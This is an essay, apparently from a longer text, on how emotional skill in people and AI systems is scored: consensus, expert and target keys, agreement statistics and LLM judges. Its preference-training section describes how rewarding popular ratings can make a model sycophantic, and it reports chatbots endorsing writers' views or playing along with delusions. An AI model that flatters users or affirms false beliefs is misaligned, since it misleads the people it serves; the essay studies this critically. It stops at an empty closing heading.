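# Judging Machine Empathy by Popular Consensus or by Expert Standards

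## How emotional skill is scored in people and in AI systems

Emotional intelligence, as psychologists test it, is skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. Researchers have measured it in people since the 1990s by setting problems and scoring the answers. They now set similar problems for AI systems, such as what to write back to someone in distress. Any such test needs a rule for telling better answers from worse ones. The rule can be based on what most people say, what specialists say or what the person with the feelings says, and these can conflict.

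Ordinary people and experts may disagree about which reply is better, which raises the question of whose ranking should count. In an invented example, someone writes to a chatbot, "My sister had a birthday dinner and didn't invite me. I found out from the photos. She did it to humiliate me and I'm done with her." One reply is, "I'm so sorry. That was a cruel thing to do to you, and you have every right to walk away from someone who treats you like that." Another is, "Finding out from photos must have really hurt. I can't tell from here why she left you out. Has she said anything that makes you think she meant to humiliate you?" A hundred people recruited online might well prefer the first reply because it is warm and takes the writer's side. A counsellor might prefer the second because it comforts the writer without confirming a guess about the sister's motives. The writer might prefer the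 first that evening and the second a month later.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with real replies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post three times: with no assigned role, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing. The friend replies also agreed more with the writer's reading of events and judgement of other people, while the therapist replies agreed less and offered more alternative readings. The shifts in agreement and alternative readings were modest, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. When 94 American adults rated a sample of the replies for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, the friend replies averaged 2.87 and the therapist replies 2.78, which is almost the same. Unlike the invented crowd,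 these raters did not favour agreement, but their ratings did not reflect the difference in it either. The study did not follow the people who had written the posts, so it doesn't show which kind of reply would have done them more good.

### Emotional intelligence as an ability

Psychologists use the term "ability emotional intelligence" for emotional skill measured by problems with scored answers, rather than by people's own descriptions of their skill. The two are barely related. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) gave 3,000 people both a test and a questionnaire about their own emotional skills, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.07.

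The theory behind the test goes back to *Emotional intelligence* (Salovey and Mayer, 1990), and since 1997 Mayer and Salovey have divided the ability into four areas. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT)* (Brackett and Salovey, 2006) gives sample tasks for each. For perceiving emotions, test-takers rate how much of a given emotion a photographed face expresses. For using emotions to help thinking, they might judge how closely shame resembles "cold" or "sweet", or which mood suits which kind of work. For understanding emotions, which covers how feelings combine and change, they might name the feeling that combines acceptance, joy and warmth. For managing emotions, they read a short story about another person and rate how well several courses of action would work. Answering a distressed message draws most obviously on managing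 emotions, but it also requires perceiving them, since a reply can mistake hurt for anger.

The first full test of the four areas was the Multifactor Emotional Intelligence Scale (MEIS). Mayer, Caruso and Salovey gave it to 503 adults and 229 adolescents in *Emotional intelligence meets traditional standards for an intelligence* (1999). In 2002 they published a shorter successor, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), which became the best-known ability test. It has 141 questions in eight tasks, two for each area. The 2025 revision, the MSCEIT 2, has 83 scored questions. It renames the second area "Connecting Emotions", meaning the ability to relate emotions to bodily sensations, images and the like, and replaces the scoring method.

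### Scoring keys

A scoring key sets how much credit each answer to a test question, or item, earns. In consensus scoring, the credit depends on how many people in a general sample gave the same answer. *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (Barchard and Russell, 2006) describes two common versions. Proportion scoring gives each answer a credit equal to the share of the sample that chose it. Mode scoring gives 1 to the most popular answer and 0 to all the others.

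Suppose an item shows a woman's face and asks how much sadness it expresses, with five options from none to extreme, and the sample's answers split as follows.

| Option | Share of the sample | Credit under proportion scoring | Credit under mode scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 10% | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.20 | 0 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.40 | 1 |
| 5 (extreme) | 10% | 0.10 | 0 |

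A test-taker who picks the fourth option earns 0.40 under proportion scoring and 1 under mode scoring. One who picks the third earns 0.20 and 0 respectively. The sample's own average is the sum of each option's share multiplied by its credit, which is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.26 under proportion scoring and 0.40 under mode scoring. Proportion scoring gives minority answers some credit, but nobody can earn more than 0.40 on this item. If 90 per cent of the sample agreed on an item, the maximum would be 0.90. Items that divide people therefore count for less in the total, and some of these may be the hard ones.

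Expert scoring gives credit based on the answers or ratings of people chosen for their knowledge. The original MSCEIT offered an expert key alongside its general one, based on the answers of 21 members of the International Society for Research on Emotions. Credit was calculated the same way with both keys. In Brackett and Salovey's example, if 71 per cent of the experts see a moderate amount of sadness in a face, a test-taker who gives that answer earns 0.71. The experts did not confer, so credit still depended on how many people chose each answer, but in a smaller and more knowledgeable group.

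In veridical scoring, experts work together to set the answer key from published research and drop items on which they cannot agree. Critics proposed this method in 2001 during a dispute over whether an answer can be correct because it is popular, and the MSCEIT 2 uses a version of it. Mayer and colleagues recruited eight psychologists with published work in the field and gave them manuals of 12 to 22 pages on the research behind each area. The panel marked every option as worth full, partial or no credit, discussed their disagreements and dropped six of the 159 draft items. A test author can also take the answers from a single theory of emotion, but then any mistake in the theory carries over into the key.

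Target scoring takes the correct answer from the person whose emotion is being judged. If the woman in the photograph reports that she felt only slightly sad, the second option is correct, even though four in five of the sample chose something else. Many items cannot be scored this way because they are not about a particular person's feelings, such as the item asking what acceptance, joy and warmth add up to. Target scoring is nearly always possible for a chatbot's reply, because the person who shared the problem and read the answer can be asked.

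### Scoring an open reply

Some tests of AI systems keep the fixed options. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, a 2026 study, for example, scored classification tasks by exact match with a key. It needed another method for conversation, because open replies have no fixed options and a scorer can't look up what share of the sample chose each one. Two good replies may not have a sentence in common, so somebody has to read and judge each one.

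Consensus in crowd ratings differs from consensus on the MSCEIT, where the key came from a general sample's own answers to the test questions. Crowd raters, who have no special training, instead judge another party's replies to someone else's distressed message. Judging a reply is a different skill from writing one, and perhaps an easier one. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues found that people feel empathy but systematically fail to put it into words. The same people could still reliably identify replies that followed the norms of good empathic communication as more empathic. A consensus of what people would write may therefore set a lower standard than a consensus of what they admire.

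The finding also separates two meanings of "empathy." Felt empathy is a state of the speaker. Empathic communication consists of words that acknowledge a person's feelings and situation so that the person feels understood, whatever the speaker feels. A tired nurse can communicate empathically while feeling little empathy, and even a devoted friend who feels a lot of it can say something clumsy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) rate only the words, not empathy as a trait. Such ratings are all that a scoring key for AI replies needs, and they require no view on whether a model feels anything.

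Raters usually work with scales. Kumar and colleagues had raters assess 200 conversations, in which one person shares a trouble and another offers support, using four published or newly devised sets of questions with scales of three, five or seven points. The questions set part of the standard before anyone recruits a crowd or a panel. One set asks how far the reply would make the recipient feel understood, so the rater has to guess what the recipient would report. Another asks whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, which a rater can check against the text. It also asks about unsolicited advice, which its designers count as a fault even if the rater likes advice.

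The alternative is to show raters two replies and ask which is better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text on training methods, describes such comparisons as simple but likely to hide how strong a preference is. If one rater finds the first reply to the sister's message slightly warmer and another thinks that reply could break up a family, their opposing votes count equally.

Developers collect comparisons of this kind on a large scale for preference training, which adjusts a model towards the replies that people or a learned scorer rate higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual procedure in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good answers. The model then writes several answers to each prompt, people rank or compare them, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they train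 the first model to score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its starting point. Companies repeat the cycle as new ratings come in. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons.

The choice of scoring key matters more in preference training than in testing people. A faulty key gives a person the wrong score without changing them, but training on faulty ratings affects every reply the model later gives. Suppose most raters pick the first reply to the sister's message. The data record that choice, but not whether raters liked the reply because it was kind or because it condemned the sister, and training can strengthen both. This is one way a model can become sycophantic, which means telling users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against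 their interests.

### LLM judges and agreement between raters

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores replies. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how the judge receives one or more replies, a set of criteria and sometimes a reference answer, then returns a score or ranking, often with an explanation. Developers use the results to compare systems, label data and train new models, where the judge can replace the human raters of the second stage.

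Using an LLM as a judge still requires a choice between crowd and expert standards, because people must write the judge's criteria and decide whose ratings to check it against. The choice of ratings can change how well the judge appears to perform. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites one judge that agreed with at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but with the majority of the experts only 51 per cent of the time.

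Raw percentages like these flatter raters, because two people who both say "yes" to nearly everything will agree often without looking. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose two raters each call 90 per cent of replies empathic. If they assigned the label at random at that rate, they would still agree on 82 per cent of replies (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90 per cent, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. In one study in the healthcare review, raw agreement of 0.80 corresponded to a kappa of 0.59.

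On a scale with several points, a small disagreement should count for less than a large one, and weighted kappa makes that adjustment. Li, Gao and Yu (2023) describe the two usual weighting schemes in *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*. On a five-point scale, linear weights count ratings one point apart as 0.75 of an agreement and ratings two points apart as 0.50. Quadratic weights count them as about 0.94 and 0.75. Both schemes give no credit for ratings at opposite ends of the scale. When Li and colleagues recalculated one radiologist's agreement with a reference standard on how tumours had responded to treatment, the same data gave a kappa of 0.57 without weights, 0.67 with linear weights and 0.75 with quadratic weights.

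Chi and colleagues use the quadratic version. Agreement between their two annotators, both from a university counselling programme, was 0.80 on how soothing a reply was but only 0.40 on how far it endorsed the writer's view, with a wide margin of error. The two replies about the sister differ on endorsement, and experts may not share a single standard for judging it.

High agreement among raters does not establish that a score is valid. Validity is how far evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score. Chehbouni and colleagues distinguish random error, which makes a measure unreliable, from systematic error, which makes it invalid. Raters who share a bias make the same mistakes, and these count as agreement when kappa is calculated. A score can also be valid for one use but not another. The average of many crowd ratings may be good evidence of how a reply strikes readers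 but poor evidence of whether it helps the person who received it.

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* compared four LLM judges with a panel of 15 counselling experts on 18 sessions of simulated counselling in Japanese. The judges whose scores varied least between runs were not reliably the ones closest to the experts, and all four rated the overall quality of the sessions higher than the experts did.

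*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tests seven LLM judges more directly, using edited texts. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the style and change it when an edit slightly alters the meaning. The judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts after style edits and 0.319 for changing them after meaning edits. They tended to notice when a claim became broader but to miss when it became more definite. An edit from "she may have meant to hurt you" to "she meant to hurt you" makes the claim more definite, so there is some reason to worry about LLM judges of emotional support. However, the two judges that Chi and colleagues used came reasonably close to the trained annotators' averaged ratings on endorsement, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65.

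## The case for popular consensus

Defenders of popular consensus think that counting votes is a reasonable way to mark a test of emotional skill, though not a physics exam, because emotional skill concerns how people feel and react, and the people taking the test already know a good deal about that. They also argue on statistical grounds that the average of many people's answers can be right even when most of the individual answers are some way off.

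### Emotional knowledge as shared knowledge

In 2001 the psychologists Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews gave the MEIS, the forerunner of the MSCEIT, to a new sample and found that the popular key and the expert key often ranked people differently. They suggested that questions about emotions may have no objective answers, and that a test scored by consensus may measure conformity. The test's designers, Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, replied the same year in *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence*. They start from the idea that emotions carry information about relationships. People get angry when something blocks a goal, afraid when something threatens them, and happy when someone they love loves them back. These links are regular enough to count as meanings. Some of them probably evolved, for which Mayer and colleagues cite Paul Ekman's cross-cultural research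 on facial expressions. People learn the rest from one another. Knowing how most people would react to a situation is therefore part of knowing what an emotion means, even though individuals sometimes react differently.

On this view, expertise in emotion differs from expertise in physics. Physicists can show that heavy objects don't fall faster than light ones, however many people believe they do, because physicists have run experiments on things that ordinary life teaches little about. An emotion researcher studies people, and so, in the words of Mayer and colleagues, "becomes the expert to some extent by studying the group consensus". In their example, researchers can reliably tell a genuine smile from a tense, false one, and the public as a whole can probably do so too, with more mistakes. If expertise in emotion generally works this way, experts and the public give the same answers,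 but experts give them more consistently.

Mayer and colleagues give a counterexample in which the public and experts disagree. If asked why Billy beat up Bobby, most people would say that Billy was unhappy with himself, but research at the time suggested that bullies tend to think well of themselves. Mayer and colleagues play down this example because, they argue, psychologists often reverse their findings. They also expect such disagreements to become easier to detect once the field has textbooks that experts agree on.

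The concession seems larger than they suggest. The bullying question is about a cause, and people can meet many bullies without testing their explanation of bullying. The argument from shared meanings is strong for questions about what someone feels, but much weaker for those about what caused a behaviour or what will change it. In the message about the sister's birthday dinner, a crowd is a good authority on whether the writer is hurt, but has no special knowledge of why the sister left her out or whether cutting off contact will leave the writer better off in a year.

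### Conformity and convergent thinking

Roberts, Zeidner and Matthews thought conformity mattered, since it affects how people get on in life. But they considered it "highly misleading to label it as an intelligence", because it describes the fit between a person and their surroundings. They added that the emotionally intelligent person is sometimes the nonconformist, such as an artist who finds a new way to express a feeling.

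Mayer and colleagues respond by distinguishing convergent thinking, the ability to find a correct answer, from conventional thinking, a narrowness of outlook. Most intelligence tests measure convergent thinking. When a reader takes the same point from a passage as everyone else, the reader has understood it, and nobody calls that conformity. Creative people need convergent thinking too. A composer doesn't become original by playing off key, and a novelist who can't predict how readers will feel about a character is unlikely to move them.

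They illustrate this with a creativity task in which people wrote a story combining the emotions "serene, bewildered, and impulsive". In one highly rated answer, the narrator stands on a peaceful clifftop, feels a sudden urge to jump, cannot understand it, and holds back to avoid destroying the peace. The situation is unusual, but the story works because the writer knew what the three emotions mean to other people.

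The reply shows that someone can score well without being a conformist, but not that the test can distinguish such a person from a conformist. A person who understands why most people see sadness in a face gets the same credit as one who simply shares the majority's habits. The comparison with reading also assumes that there is a correct answer to converge on, which the critics doubted.

### When a crowd's average can replace experts

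The statistical argument comes from psychologists at the US Army Research Institute. In *Using Consensus Based Measurement to Assess Emotional Intelligence*, Legree, Psotka and colleagues (2005) wanted to test kinds of practical knowledge that have no certified experts. Similarly, a vocabulary test in colonial America would have had to rely on what ordinary speakers meant by "hickory". In their method, test-takers read about a situation and rate several possible responses. The average rating of each response serves as the answer key, and people score better the closer their ratings are to it.

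The method depends on how ratings change as people gain expertise. Suppose a man has just lost his father, and people rate, on a scale from 1 to 9, the idea of asking whether he would like company. Experts' ratings range from 6 to 8 and average 7. Ordinary people's ratings range from 3 to 9, but those that are too low balance those that are too high, so they also average 7. In this example, expertise narrows the spread without changing the average, so the crowd's average is as good a scoring key as the experts'. Individuals still earn different scores because some give ratings much further from 7 than others do.

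Now suppose they rate telling him to keep busy and not dwell on it. Ordinary people give this an average of 7, while experts, who have seen how the advice turns out, give it an average of 4. Here the experts' knowledge has changed their average, and the answer key based on ordinary people's ratings is wrong. Recruiting ten thousand ordinary people wouldn't correct it, because a larger sample would only make the average of 7 more precise.

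A standard formula covers both cases. If raters make their errors independently, apart from one error they all share, then

expected squared error of the average = b² + s²/n

where b is the shared error, s is the spread of individual ratings and n is the number of raters. Take 200 ordinary people with a spread of 2 points. Their independent errors contribute only 4/200, or 0.02. Four experts with a spread of 1 point and no shared error have an expected squared error of 1/4, or 0.25. The crowd therefore gives the better key as long as its shared error stays below about half a point. A small panel of experts is noisy, and this is a real advantage of crowds, but it disappears quickly once the crowd has a misconception in common.

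Legree and colleagues explain why independent errors might be normal. People learn practical skills from experience, and each beginner has had only a few experiences, which differ from other people's. Beginners' mistakes therefore differ, while what they have learned correctly overlaps. A large group of moderately experienced people may also have encountered more kinds of situations between them than a few experts have. On this view, agreement is a sign of knowledge. If two people's answers each correlate 0.9 with the truth, they should correlate 0.81 with each other, and if each correlates 0.5 with the truth, only 0.25. This calculation assumes that the truth is the only thing making their answers agree.

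They report three comparisons between a scoring key from ordinary test-takers and one from experts. The correlation of keys measures how closely the two groups' average ratings rise and fall together across responses. The correlation of scores measures how similarly the two keys rank the people tested.

| Test | Ordinary group | Expert group | Correlation of keys | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
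| Supervisors' handling of people | 193 test-takers | A small panel | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Sergeants' supervisory skill | 1,891 test-takers | 88 experts | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Military leadership | 355 cadets | 50 lieutenant colonels | 0.96 | Above 0.995 |

The researchers had expected the keys for the supervisors' test, which has 198 responses to 49 situations, to correlate between 0.40 and 0.60. They had planned to build a new key from the better scorers and repeat the process. The correlation was 0.72, or an estimated 0.95 after correcting for noise in the ratings, so they dropped the plan.

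The leadership test is the most informative because the groups differed so much in experience. The lieutenant colonels had served for 18 years on average, and the cadets had barely started. Their keys were almost identical, yet the colonels outscored even the top quarter of the cadets, by 0.82 to 0.73. A crowd can therefore produce a key that identifies people more skilled than its own members. The key deteriorated only when Legree and colleagues built it from the bottom quarter of the cadets. It still correlated 0.85 with the colonels' key, but where the colonels rated two actions one point apart, these cadets rated them only about a third of a point apart, as one would expect if many of them were guessing. Similarly, on the MSCEIT, the 21 emotion researchers agreed with one another more (kappa 0.43) than two samples of ordinary test-takers did (0.31 and 0.38).

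These correlations do not rule out errors in the crowd's key. Many of the responses on such tests are plainly good or plainly bad, and any two groups will agree about those. The key could misjudge a few responses that experts have learned to judge correctly, and this would barely lower a correlation of 0.96. Cadets and colonels also belong to the same army and may share its mistakes. Legree and colleagues admit that they cannot yet predict which kinds of question will show a moving average. They expect the method to do badly when new information has reached only the experts or only the public, or when a population has split into camps.

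Their driving study avoids part of this problem by using an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and it is the chapter's best evidence that a consensus key can capture something true. Army soldiers rated how much a driver should slow down, from 0 to 20 miles per hour, in each of 14 conditions, such as snow, worn tyres or being upset about family finances. Legree and colleagues scored each soldier by how far their ratings were from the average soldier's. Scores on this test and on a second driving test correlated between −0.11 and −0.20 with the soldiers' crash records, so soldiers with better scores tended to have fewer crashes. The link was strongest for a group of items mostly about the driver's own condition, such as stress at work. Even a correlation of −0.20 accounts for only 4 per cent of the differences in drivers' crash records, but crashes are rare and partly a matter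 of luck, and few stable traits predict them this well.

Another of their results is harder to interpret. Recruits continued strings of Xs and Os that followed no rule, so no continuation was correct, yet the recruits' consensus scores still correlated with general intelligence. Apparently a consensus score can track a real ability even when the answers it rewards aren't correct.

*Silicon Minds versus Human Hearts* (Akben, Gude and Ajjan, 2025) shows that pooling people's answers improves accuracy on a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The average person picked the intended word for 71 per cent of the photographs. When groups of 5 to 90 people voted and the most popular word was taken as the group's answer, the estimated accuracy was 99.8 per cent. This somewhat overstates how accurate crowds are, since the test's designers had kept only photographs for which most of their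 pilot judges chose the intended word. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90 per cent, but pooling its answers over many runs raised this only to 95.9 per cent, and adding runs made little difference. Pooling helps the model less because it tends to repeat the same mistakes from run to run, while different people make different ones. Adding runs therefore increases n in the formula but leaves b unchanged.

### What happens to smaller groups

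A population can also contain groups that differ in what they regard as normal. The critics' rejoinder, *Slow Down, You Move Too Fast* (2001), accepted that different keys now agreed better, but objected that the tests neglected group differences in normal social behaviour. Mayer and colleagues had themselves left open whether the consensus is the same in Western and non-Western societies.

The size of the problem depends on how the scoring key converts an answer's popularity into points. In *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests*, MacCann, Roberts and colleagues (2004) tried five methods on 102 people's answers to two MSCEIT tasks and found proportion scoring and mode scoring the most promising. Barchard and Russell then worked out how each of these two methods affects a minority's scores.

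Mode scoring is biased against smaller groups. Suppose 800 women and 200 men judge a face. Sixty per cent of the women see sadness and 40 per cent see tiredness, while the men split the other way. In the whole sample 560 people chose sadness, so sadness scores 1 and tiredness 0. The women average 0.60 and the men 0.40. With 200 women and 800 men, the averages would swap, although nobody's ability to read faces had changed. A group's average is highest when its own most popular answer gets the credit, and the larger group usually determines which answer gets it. If the smaller group consists of experts, the experts therefore score lower.

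Under proportion scoring, where an answer's score is the share of the sample that chose it, a minority does not necessarily lose credit. In Barchard and Russell's example, 50 per cent of Group A choose the first option, 25 per cent the second and 12.5 per cent each of the other two. Group B splits evenly between the first two options. Scored by its own shares, Group A averages 0.344. Scored by Group B's shares, it averages 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.375. Group A scores higher under Group B's key because that key gives more credit for the second option, Group A's second most popular answer.

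This is less conclusive than it seems, because most uses of a test depend on how one group does compared with another. If Group A makes up a fifth of the combined sample, it averages 0.369 and Group B 0.475. If it makes up four fifths, it averages 0.350 and Group B 0.400. Group A's own score is higher when it is the minority, but it trails by about twice as much. Whenever two groups answer differently, each does better relative to the other as its share of the sample grows, so proportion scoring reduces the larger group's advantage but does not remove it.

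Barchard and Russell make an exception for groups that disagree completely. If everyone in a group of 80 picks one answer and everyone in a group of 20 picks another, the first group averages 0.80 and the second 0.20. They think such a split is unlikely on most ability tests but possible where answers depend on values or beliefs. Advice to someone in distress often depends on both. Communities differ over what a person owes a sister who has hurt them, so a popular key for replies to that message would partly reflect which community supplied more raters.

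Neither obvious remedy works well. Giving each group its own scoring key assumes that all groups are equally skilled, requires roughly 100 people from every group, and may be illegal in decisions such as hiring. Using experts leaves the same problem, because the larger faction on the panel sets the key.

### A consensus key for language models

*Emotional Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early application of consensus scoring to AI. It introduced the Situational Evaluation of Complex Emotional Understanding (SECEU), a test that both people and models could take. The test has 40 short stories. In one, a character named Wang thinks he did badly in a mathematics competition and then learns that he came in the top ten. For each story, the test-taker divides 10 points among four emotions the character might feel, which for Wang are surprised, joyful,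 puzzled and proud.

The key came from 541 university students in China, aged 17 to 30, and consists of the average points they gave each emotion. For each story the score is the distance between the test-taker's four numbers (x) and the key's four numbers (k):

d = √[(x₁ − k₁)² + (x₂ − k₂)² + (x₃ − k₃)² + (x₄ − k₄)²]

The final score is the average distance over the 40 stories, and a lower score is better. The students averaged 2.79. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, averaged 1.89. On an IQ-style scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, GPT-4 had an "EQ" of 117, higher than that of 89 per cent of the students.

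Wang and colleagues also checked whether the models did worse on the same stories that people found difficult. Koala had the lowest score, but its pattern of difficulty was one of the most similar to people's. OpenAI's small early model Babbage matched the average student's score, but tended slightly to do better on the stories people found harder. A model can evidently match the human average without understanding the stories as people do.

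Babbage's score of 100 was suspicious in itself. Babbage and the larger Curie, which scored 102, almost matched the far more capable GPT-3.5-turbo, which scored 103. Paech (2023), in *EQ-Bench*, attributed this partly to the answer key, arguing that a standard made from average answers may limit the highest scores to roughly the level of the average person.

The two answer keys that Wang and colleagues print as examples suggest how this can happen. In one story a model aeroplane crashes, but its maker spots a part she could improve. The students' averages were 3.56 for expectant, 3.09 for excited, 1.78 for joyful and 1.57 for frustrated. In the other, a woman has a tumour that doctors will probably be unable to cure, and the averages were 3.45 for desperate, 2.04 for fear, 2.17 for helpless and 2.33 for sad. Averaging has pulled the scores in both keys toward the middle. A test-taker who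 ignored the stories and gave every emotion 2.5 points would be 1.69 from the first key and 1.12 from the second. Both distances are smaller than GPT-4's average over the whole test and much smaller than the average student's. On these two stories the test rewards giving every emotion the same score, but two stories can't represent all forty, and other keys may be more lopsided.

*The Scoring Challenge of Emotional Intelligence Ability Tests* (Huyghe, Hovasapian and Fontaine, 2022) describes the general fault, which is that consensus scores mix three properties of a person's ratings. These are shape (which options the person rates above which), elevation (how high the ratings are overall) and scatter (how far apart they are). According to earlier research cited in the paper, only shape carries information about emotional skill, while the other two also reflect habits such as a preference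 for the high end of a scale. SECEU's fixed total of 10 points removes differences in elevation but not in scatter, so cautious answers have an advantage. Correlating a person's ratings with the key would avoid this, because an even split has no shape and would earn nothing.

Paech's own solution, EQ-Bench, uses reference answers that Paech chose instead of the crowd's, and dialogues instead of SECEU's stories. It separates the models much more widely, with scores of 62.5 for the best version of GPT-4 and 9.3 for Curie. But Paech also changed the questions and the rating format, so the wider spread can't be attributed to the reference answers alone.

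Other developers still use human averages as the standard. *RECAP* (2025), which presents a method for making medical chatbots reason about patients' emotions, still uses SECEU and counts a smaller distance from the human consensus as an improvement. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) scores models by how well their readings of emotion in arguments correlate with those of the average human annotator, though some of the utterances had only two annotators, a very small sample for a consensus.

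### Scoring well by being typical

Consensus keys have a further problem when the test-taker is a machine. Suppose people's answers to an item split 60, 20, 10 and 10 per cent. Under proportion scoring, the average person earns

0.60 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.42

A machine that always gives the most common answer scores 0.60. It outscores the average person because people give unusual answers on some items, not because it detects anything in the question that they miss.

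The advantage is built into the scoring, because the average person's credit is a weighted average of the credits for all the answers and can never exceed the credit for the most common one. If people's answers to 20 such items were independent draws from these percentages, their average scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.05. The machine would be more than three and a half standard deviations above the mean, which is over 150 on an IQ-like scale. Real people differ in skill, which widens the spread and lowers that figure, but the machine would still look exceptional.

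Language models resemble this machine to some extent. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's ratings of pictures correlated with average human ratings at 0.81 for arousal and 0.89 for pleasantness. Its ratings also varied less between runs than human ratings varied between people.

Defenders of consensus can reasonably reply that it is difficult to give the most common answer every time. To do so in an unfamiliar situation, a test-taker has to know how people would respond to it, which is what an expert on emotions knows, according to Mayer and colleagues. A person who managed this on every item would be an unusually good judge of others, so there would be no reason to call the score an artefact.

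A large study of common sense gives this some support. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with everyday statements and whether they thought most people would. The score combined how often a participant sided with the majority and how often they predicted it correctly. Twenty-five of the 35 models scored below the median person, so models don't automatically give typical answers. The comparison slightly favours people, because the majority was calculated from their own answers, but a version that corrected for this gave similar results. Most of the models are now old, and the statements were not specifically about emotions.

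Asking both questions also distinguishes knowing the popular answer from agreeing with it, which a single consensus score cannot do. Of the 21 people who rated the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 agreed. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus disagreed with it but correctly predicted that most people would agree. An ordinary consensus key would mark its disagreement as an error. A test of emotional skill could likewise ask what would comfort a grieving man and, separately, what most people think would comfort him. Popular opinion determines the correct answer to the second question by definition, but is only evidence for the first.

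Nguyen and colleagues found no significant correlation (0.22, across 24 models) between a model's common-sense score and how often users preferred its replies to another model's. Giving the answer most people would give apparently differs from giving the answer they like, so the arguments for consensus keys don't necessarily apply to the approval ratings that developers collect.

The reply also leaves the maximum score on the item above at 0.60. If only 10 per cent of people chose the best answer, a model that chooses it scores 0.10, whether it recognised the answer as best or picked it by accident. A popular key can show that a model knows as much about emotions as the public does, but a model that knew more would lose marks for it.

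## The case for expert standards

The argument for expert standards is that a scoring key based on the most popular answers can rank people in the wrong order, because it marks down anyone who knows better than the majority. Suppose the most popular answer is also the best on 15 of a test's 20 items, but only one person in ten picks the best answer on the other five. Under the popular key, a person who always sides with the majority scores 20, while a person who knows the best answer to every item scores 15. Only those five items could distinguish a very perceptive person from an ordinary one, and the key marks the best answer wrong on all of them.

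The early tests gave fairly precise scores for people of low ability but less precise scores for people of high ability. Zeidner and others made this criticism in 2001, and Mayer and colleagues acknowledge it in their 2025 account of the MSCEIT 2. The scoring key may not be the cause, since a test with too few hard questions has the same weakness.

In the pilot version of the MSCEIT 2, some people favoured a pleasant mood whatever the question was in a set about which moods suit which tasks. Mayer and colleagues attributed this to a reliance on positive thinking and did not change the scoring. If most of the sample had answered this way, a key based on popular consensus would have given those answers full marks. This is fairly weak evidence for expert standards, because the questions in that set worked badly in general and test-takers had complained that they were confusing.

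The argument is much stronger for emergencies. Legree and colleagues attributed the accuracy of crowds to the different experiences that ordinary people pick up. But few people have any experience of talking to someone who is psychotic or suicidal. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots with messages from people in such states. In one message, the writer claims to be dead and can't understand why everyone is behaving so normally. Under clinical guidance, therapists should not go along with a delusion, so Moore and colleagues counted a reply as appropriate only if it told the writer that they were probably alive. A kind stranger might instead ask the writer to say more about how being dead feels, and raters with no experience of delusions can all make the same well-meant mistake.

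### Polling emotion researchers

*Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT V2.0* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2003) compared the answers of the 21 researchers behind the original MSCEIT's expert key with those of 2,112 members of the public. The two groups favoured many of the same answers, but that alone doesn't make the answers right. The researchers agreed with one another more than the public did, particularly where research gives clearer answers, as it does for emotions in faces.

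Researchers can reasonably be trusted about faces because their work shows them many cases in which somebody has checked the answer, which ordinary life rarely does. But people join a research society because they study emotions, not because they handle them well. Someone can know a great deal about how fear affects memory and still be a poor judge of what to say to a frightened friend. This objection is strongest for items about managing emotions, which are also the closest to answering a distressed message. Counsellors would be a more obvious panel for those items, although years of practice don't guarantee good judgement if counsellors seldom find out how their advice turned out.

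A panel of 21 is also small. If half of all emotion researchers would choose a certain answer, the share choosing it in a random panel of 21 would typically differ from half by about 11 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 21). The same answer could easily score 0.40 with one panel and 0.60 with another.

Pooling researchers' votes keeps the main fault of the popular key, because an answer's score still depends on how many people chose it. If one researcher notices something the other 20 missed, a test-taker who also notices it scores 1/21, or about 0.05.

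### Taking the answers from a theory

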